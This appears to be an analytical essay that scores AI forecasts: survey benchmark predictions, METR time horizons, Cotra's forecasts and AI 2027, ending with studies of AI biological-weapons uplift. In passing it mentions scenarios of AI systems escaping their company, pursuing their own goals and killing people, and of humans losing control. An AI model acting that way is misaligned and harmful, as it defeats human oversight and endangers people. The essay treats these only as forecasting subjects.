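| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
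| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | Unresolved |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

### Why the benchmark forecasts came close

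The median respondent expected large gains on all five benchmarks within about a year, and AI systems made them. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The score on SWE-bench Verified was seven points lower than forecast, and the score on OSWorld was 13 points higher. The forecast was badly wrong only for Cybench, where the score rose 47 points instead of the predicted 27.

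The respondents had an easier task than the participants in the 2022 tournament. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or more, and most benchmark scores have a ceiling that limits how far anyone can underestimate them. Part of the answer also became public while the survey was open. In December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24% by the company's own testing. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 275 ranked forecasters who answered after the announcement and 138 who answered before it.

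This makes the FrontierMath forecast less impressive than it looks. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The near-perfect 40% came from pooling the two groups. Timing also affects individual rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall, but eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3.

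The RE-Bench result of 1.13 could also have been different. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved it on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks two other models might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

On Cybench, Epoch AI found that many respondents hadn't extrapolated the trend and had just reasoned that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. The survey also misled respondents by giving the record as 35%. The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

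### Revenue, biology and public concern

An out-of-date starting figure also made the revenue forecast less accurate. The survey gave the companies' total annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's total. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for about 40% of the error.

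The rest of the error was avoidable. The survey page showed OpenAI growing from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion eight months later, and Anthropic growing tenfold in about 15 months. Continuing each company's growth rate to the end of 2025 gives about $18 billion for OpenAI and $6 billion for Anthropic, or $24 billion before counting the much smaller xAI. That is still too low, but far closer than the median forecast. Many respondents said they had assumed growth of two or three times a year, which was too slow even for 2024.

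About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Averaged over the seven numerical questions, 77% of the ranges contained it. For revenue only 58% did, which means many respondents were both wrong and too confident about revenue.

The forecasts about OpenAI's risk levels scored worse than they appear to in the table. Respondents gave the rises in cybersecurity and autonomy only a 60% and 65% chance, and the biological rise 30%. The average Brier score on these three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each, though three questions are too few to conclude much.

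OpenAI's definition explains why the biological forecast went wrong. A model could reach the high level either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a biological, chemical or nuclear threat. Many respondents argued that inventing a new threat was too hard for AI, and Epoch AI believes they were right. But they underestimated the second route, which depends on uplift, or how much better people do with AI than without it.

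Resolving the biology question as "yes" also required some judgment. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and the new categories didn't match the old ones, so the organisers at first planned to leave the question unresolved. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the final rulings. He had entered forecasts himself, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of this conflict of interest.

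Respondents expected public concern to rise at least fourfold, and it rose by roughly half. In a poll of 1,000 people, that difference is about 14 answers. Some respondents expected job losses or fears about safety to alarm people within the year. Others probably picked a small round number without much thought. The question was a poor measure of concern, because Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem, and someone who worries about AI can still answer "inflation".

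### Short timelines, long timelines

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, although a year of rapid progress should have favored them. Their average score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the later group, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time.

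People who expected high-level machine intelligence sooner tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This made their forecasts more accurate on benchmarks like Cybench, where the typical forecast was too low, and less accurate on ones like SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's own staff beat most respondents on Cybench but forecast scores that were too high on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified.

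People who expect the same benchmark scores next year can also differ by decades on when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland expected general AI in about 2031. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away, mainly because he considers benchmarks a weak guide to whether AI can do real jobs.

The survey gives little support for the idea that HLMI is on track for 2030, the group's median date. The AI Futures Project suggests that a naive reading of the group's accurate benchmark forecasts would imply this, but people who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would also put HLMI on track for later dates. AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, with new questions on how much AI speeds up work. Those forecasts come due at the end of December.

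### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters who extend trends need a measure they can track for years. Most benchmarks are of little use for this because models soon approach the maximum score. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, has no upper limit in principle, and it has become the most widely quoted trend in AI forecasting.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve has this form:

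P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

When the task length t equals the model's horizon h, the chance of success is 50%. The number b sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1 has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one, so its horizon at 80% success is a quarter of its horizon at 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one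 that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the code would usually be faster.

### Too few long tasks

The method works best when a model fails at many tasks and succeeds at many others. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, and the best models began to fail at very few of them.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed but still ran from under 3 hours to 12. The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 hours to 66. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on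 this set.

Adding new tasks also changes the estimates for models already tested. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March METR corrected a statistical error, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that this cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

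The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

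Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't always take the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models went through the easier range in 2023 and 2024. If Fithian is right, each doubling since then has taken more improvement than the earlier ones did, so a steady doubling time would mean AI progress has sped up.

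### Twenty months of doubling

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about one hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR noted that it might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported the faster rate. In November 2026, 20 months after March 2025, the horizon would be about 7 hours with a seven-month doubling time (2<sup>20/7</sup>) and 32 hours with a four-month doubling time (2<sup>5</sup>).

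In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the rate at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The table starts each rate from one hour in March 2025.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
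|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 hours |
| 185 days | ryan_greenblatt, for 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 23 hours |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 47 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's measurement had reached 27 hours. Growth from one hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of almost four, while the four-month trend was too high by less than a fifth. The rate ryan_greenblatt measured in August 2025, 15 months in advance, was about as close as the four-month trend.

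But the one-hour figure came from METR's old tasks and the 27-hour figure from new, harder ones. In the January revision, changing the tasks moved some horizons by more than half. If the new tasks distort the 27 hours by 55% in either direction, the comparable figure is between 17 and 42 hours. Doubling times of seven months and 185 days give results below that range, while 135 days and four months give results inside it. METR's latest rate of 3.6 months would have given 47 hours, so either the new tasks give older models shorter horizons or the best current models are below METR's trend line.

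An earlier comparison avoids the problem. On the task set that METR adopted in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the same tasks in February 2026. Doubling every seven months would have given only 3 hours by then, which is below even the bottom of the wide interval around Opus 4.6's estimate. Horizons had therefore outpaced the long-run trend before METR changed the tasks again, yet in spring 2026 the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected roughly the trend's pace.

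Forecasters must choose where a trend line starts before they can use it as a simple baseline. In this case, recent data gave a better forecast than the whole history, as they did for company revenue. But relying on recent data is risky, because a growth rate based on six models can be a fluke, and a temporary burst can look like a new trend. Growth may have sped up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. If so, growth might slow once this training uses a large share of their computing power.

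It will also get harder to check whether forecasts and trend lines are holding up. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour benchmark tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions that a computer can mark. AI companies can train models most easily on this kind of task, so the trend may exaggerate progress on other kinds of task. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

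METR's November update included some work that calls for judgment. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap may be much larger in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. One projection put the horizon for 80% success at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes.

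Part of that gap comes from the projection. METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, as in the example above, it is nearly 7 hours, which is still more than 30 times as long as 12 minutes. Some real requests may be vague or impossible for anyone, which would lower the figure for OpenAI without showing that its models are weak. Even so, METR's trend alone is not enough to support a forecast that AI will soon do a week's work.

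Revenue is evidence on the other side, since customers paid almost twice as much in 2025 as a group of enthusiasts had predicted. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who forecast when AI will replace human programmers, now use revenue and measured gains in programmers' speed alongside the time horizon. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they do this because nobody knows how long the horizon would need to be, or whether any length would be enough.

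### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. She made much the same mistakes as other respondents, overestimating most of the benchmarks and forecasting revenue of about $17 billion.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the new year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the trend since 2019 continued, the longest horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. Her median implied a doubling every five months.

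METR published its result for Opus 4.6 five weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had since joined METR, wrote on 5 March that 24 hours already seemed much too low. Because the 12-hour estimate had a wide interval, she also considered the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

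The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November is much closer to Cotra's January median than to her March guess. If it is still the longest reported horizon on 31 December, the January forecast she abandoned will have been nearly right. This doesn't quite refute the March guess, which was about tasks like those in the old set. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks, but had not worked out how they would affect her forecast. Nobody knows what today's models would score on the old set, because they are too capable for it to measure.

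She also named ten things AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, giving five of them a chance of about 80% and the other five about 20%. In August she reviewed them with help from two AI models.

| Field | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
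| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

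Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Cotra thought AI had met the spirit of the harder mathematics forecast because it had settled more than a dozen open questions. Critics replied that it could not explain its results well enough to write the paper.

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of the year. By mid-August, it had reached between two and four. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't show that, because her probabilities implied roughly the same number for August. Mathematics is the clearest case of faster progress. She had also expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by the end of the year, and AI had reached 94% by September.

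Her revenue forecast did better than it had the year before. She gave a median of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI at about $50 billion. That makes about $118 billion without xAI, though the forecast depends on December's revenue.

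Cotra also forecast events much nearer to catastrophe. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems. In March she wrote that 10% still seemed about right, even though she now expected much longer time horizons. If the year ends without full automation, her Brier score on that question will be 0.01, close to the 0 that someone who had thought it impossible would get.

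## AI 2027 and other think-tank forecasts

Cotra had made a much longer-range forecast in 2020, while at Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* used estimates of the human brain's computing power to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story that follows the development of AI almost month by month. A few people built each of these forecasts from their own model of how AI develops. This let them explain their dates in far more detail than is possible with a survey or a market price, but their errors were not averaged out across a large group of forecasters.

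### A date derived from the brain

Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, which comes to about 10<sup>24</sup> over the first thirty years of life (about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds). She used that total as one "anchor", a rough guide to how much computing a machine would need to learn what people learn. Her highest anchor was about 10<sup>41</sup> calculations, her estimate of the total done by the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors. Four more anchors, based on the size of the brain or the genome, fell in between. She weighted the anchors by judgment.

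Then she estimated how much computing a developer could buy in each future year:

computing available = spending on the largest training run × calculations per dollar

Both quantities rise over time, while better algorithms reduce the computing that a machine needs. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then roughly the total weight of the anchors that developers can afford by that year. Astral Codex Ten gives this probability as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

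In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from larger models, but he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. Cotra badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, assuming that they would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI later estimated, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), that this requirement had halved about every eight months for language models. At that rate it would fall about 33,000-fold over a decade, compared with 16-fold if it halved every two and a half years.

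Yudkowsky rejected the whole method at the time and expected AI sooner. He has been right about the direction of the error so far, though he offered few numbers that anyone could score. Cotra corrected herself quickly. In August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey that summer still put human-level machines in 2060.

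### Writing AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They described it as a best guess and their goal as "predictive accuracy". They wrote about the period up to mid-2025 first, then about what would follow from it, and continued until they reached an ending, after which they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games and expert comments, and published separate forecasts of computing power, timing and the goals that AI might have.

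In the story, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that speeds up the company's own research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI efforts into one project. AI takes over coding in early 2027, then research. By the end of that year it is far better than people at every mental task. In one ending, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months to make its AI safer, and people survive.

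The title misled many readers because 2027 was the team's single most likely year, not their median. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades considers 2027 the most likely year but still expects AI to probably arrive later. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when they started in 2024 but had moved later by the time they published. They mostly kept the story's dates because changing them would have taken a great deal of work. Readers who took those dates as the team's forecast were therefore getting an outdated one.

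A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes ten independent guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story. It would be unfair to count the forecast as a failure because of details like these, and its authors proposed a different test.

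### The pace of progress

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means a measure is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is changing half as fast as in the scenario. The table lists some of the claims about 2025.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
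| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI 2027's clearest miss was its SWE-bench forecast. It predicted that the score would rise from 72% by 13 points within months, but the score rose by only two and a half points. AI 2027 predicted AI companies' revenue more accurately than the respondents to AI Digest's survey, who underestimated it by almost half.

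AI 2027 published its time-horizon forecast in a graph that contained an error, so its authors scored the forecast in two ways. The time horizon at 80% success was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, about a third slower than forecast, but at 1.04 times the pace the model should have produced, which is roughly on schedule. The lower figure is the fairer score for the forecast as published, because readers in April 2025 had only the faulty graph, while the higher one is a better test of the model.

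The AI Futures Project gave AI 2027 its worst mark on how much AI speeds up research. When it wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already helping. METR then ran a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The project lowered its estimate for early 2025, and by the end of the year it thought the speed-up had only reached the level at which the scenario began. This put progress on this measure at 17% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. In a reply to readers, the project said this was arguably too harsh, since AI's contribution had grown a lot during 2025 from a lower starting point.

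Averaging over categories of prediction puts the overall pace between 58% and 66%, and the authors used 65% as their headline figure. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do.

The choice changes the date. AI 2027 spreads the leap from automated coding to superintelligence across 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, the leap would instead fall 32 to 49 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. It would begin in May 2027 at 84% of the pace and in April 2028 at 58%. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power to slow, which pushed their own estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

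In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace looked more like 75%, and in August the project put it at roughly 70% to 90%. Revenue had kept growing quickly, but the project had also dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because they were old. Part of the rise from 65% may therefore come from leaving out a prediction that was badly wrong.

The August review found two more misses. China had not merged its AI companies, although the story's estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind looked roughly right. The largest error was about public concern, which had not increased in the poll the authors chose. They suspected that the poll was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A member of the project later suggested that it should perhaps have left out the category, because public worry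 does not affect how fast AI develops. The reason is sensible, but it came up only after the forecast had failed, and removing the category would have raised the score.

### The figures for the end of 2026

In February the authors also listed the figures that the story implies for the end of 2026. Most can be compared with recent evidence.

| Measure | In the story, end of 2026 | Latest evidence | Verdict |
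|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) | Exceeded |
| Leading company's value | $2.5 trillion | A little over $1 trillion in spring, in private share trading | Open |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | Perhaps 7 hours | Missed |
| Speed-up of software research from AI | 1.9 times | Perhaps 1.6 to 2.4 times at Anthropic | Uncertain |

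The time-horizon forecast is too high by a factor of about 17. It was three working weeks, or 120 hours, while METR's 27-hour result at 50% success suggests only about 7 hours at 80%. In April the record at 80% was 1.5 hours, so reaching 120 hours by the end of December would have taken more than six doublings, or one about every six weeks. METR's latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The forecast curve also gets steeper over time, so being on schedule at the start of the year was weak evidence that AI would stay on schedule.

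The estimate for research comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

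The 1.7 covers all progress, including gains from buying more computers, whereas the story's 1.9 covers only software research. If computers and software research each normally supply half of the progress, and AI speeds up only the software half, that half has to run 2.4 times as fast to make the total 1.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7), well above the story's 1.9. But Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The same calculation then gives a software speed-up of 1.8, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

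Outsiders cannot narrow that range much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

These results are hard to reconcile with the forecast's model, in which AI has to handle tasks that take people weeks before it can speed up research this much. Either the ability to handle much shorter tasks is enough, or the speed-up at Anthropic is smaller than it looks.

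### Moving dates and a rival forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo kept revising their forecasts while they were grading AI 2027. Lifland's median for full coding automation moved from 2030 at publication to early 2032 by January 2026, and Kokotajlo's slipped to late 2029. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both dates about 18 months earlier, to mid-2030 for Lifland and mid-2028 for Kokotajlo. They now defined full coding automation as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software.

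Part of this change came from METR's data and part from Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6. He had thought that AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to automate coding, but he cut this to one year after seeing what the model could do. With horizons doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The AI 2027 project had also commissioned a second opinion from the company FutureSearch. Five of its forecasters adapted Kokotajlo and Lifland's models of when superhuman coders would arrive and put the median at 2032. Longterm Wiki reproduces the company's summary that this meant a wait about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. FutureSearch thought that research would hit bottlenecks, that companies would put effort into products instead, and that governments would intervene.

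During 2025 the project's forecasters drifted towards FutureSearch's date. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in April, when FutureSearch moved only from 2032 to 2031. Nobody can score either forecast yet. The government friction that FutureSearch expected has appeared, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but so far it has not visibly slowed the models' progress. If METR's assessment is even roughly right, the earlier dates now look better than 2031.

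In November the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had forecast the earliest dates in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to do all white-collar work.

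Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred for November. If the inference is correct, a 4% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.92. In August Kokotajlo had also been somewhat reassured that three ways of setting up the model, based on time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of coding, gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously steered the results towards what it already believed.

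Other forecasters think the revision went too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but not growth in the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, and these may account for some of the acceleration. He also argues that a speed-up in AI research is no evidence about how quickly AI will master other work, where data may be much harder to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were belatedly catching up with what the companies had been saying for months.

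Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a conclusion closer to the AI Futures Project's. She calculated that if the acceleration feeds on itself, simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Both forecasts rest on METR's study of a single company, so they are not independent evidence for an early date.

### Authors who grade themselves

AI 2027 is graded by its own writers, who decide which predictions to count, what to compare them with and how to average the results. They have an interest in a high score because they campaign for a slower and more careful approach to AI, and an accurate forecast helps them persuade people.

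Their record doesn't look like simple self-promotion, though. In February they passed over two averages that would have given them a better score, and in 2025 they moved their dates later although this weakened their case for urgency. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's post from autumn 2025, gave a more lenient estimate. It put the world about a month behind the story after roughly six months, a pace of about 83%. At 65%, the world would have been two months behind.

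FutureSearch's review shows how easily a reader can match a vivid story to later events. In AI 2027's chapter on May 2027, people suspected of sympathy with AI safety lose their jobs or influence. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. The political mood is similar, but the Pentagon targeted a whole company rather than individuals inside the AI project, so a forecaster who had predicted the story's events should get little credit for the Pentagon's decision. FutureSearch's reviewer admits that he cannot measure how accurate a story is.

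Even when an event matches a forecast, it can be hard to tell whether it came early or late. AI 2027 says that training AI to write code will also make it good at hacking, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this had happened with its Mythos model. In the scenario, AI is already good at hacking in late 2025, so the prediction came true a few months late. But the scenario's next model, which could hack its way out of the company and survive, appears in January 2027, so someone who matches Mythos to that passage can say the prediction came true early.

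The best defence of AI 2027 is that it gives enough dates and numbers for other people to grade it. A man in Hamburg with no connection to the project runs a public tracker of 53 of its predictions, which gives the original wording of each, the evidence for and against it, and what would change the verdict. In spring 2026 he counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only beginning to show signs of coming true, and 9 could not be tested yet. The predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track made up 51% of the total, and 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. Anyone who disagrees with his verdicts can recount, which would be impossible if AI 2027 had said only that AI would soon transform the world.

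He also noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true sooner than those about benchmarks and computing power. If this held up, it would mean that some dangers arrive before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. But his main example is Mythos, which he matched to the later passage, and most of the security and political predictions are worded loosely enough to allow that kind of choice. The benchmark predictions were too precise to allow it, and they were running late.

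Organisations that publish forecasts often grade their own. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has marked 69 of its predictions since 2018 and found 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. It reports a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. Neither figure shows how well its writers forecast, because the predictions had no stated probabilities and getting half right is only impressive if the events were unlikely. AI 2027 has the same weakness. It gives a date for most events but no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. FutureSearch and the AI 2027 team, in its separate timing forecast, did give probabilities for when superhuman coders would arrive. Those forecasts can be scored against each other once such a system exists or the dates have passed.

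## Five kinds of institution on biological weapons risk

The AI 2027 team could only guess how new abilities would lead to harm, but in biology, researchers have run experiments on the question. A think tank, several AI companies, a scientific academy, a forecasting institute and a government testing body have considered whether AI models materially help untrained people cause biological harm, and their answers seem to conflict.

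Much of the conflict comes from confusing how well models answer virology questions, what novices can do with them, and how likely anyone is to attack. A model may answer such questions better than most virologists and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Most people who could learn the skills also have no wish to hurt anyone.

### Two early trials

In RAND's 2024 study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. They had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two could also use a chatbot from 2023. Three extra teams with little background in biology also had a chatbot.

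Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, gave each plan two scores from 1 to 9, one for whether the biology would work and one for whether the operation would. Because an attack fails if either half fails, RAND combined the scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations therefore got 3 overall, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

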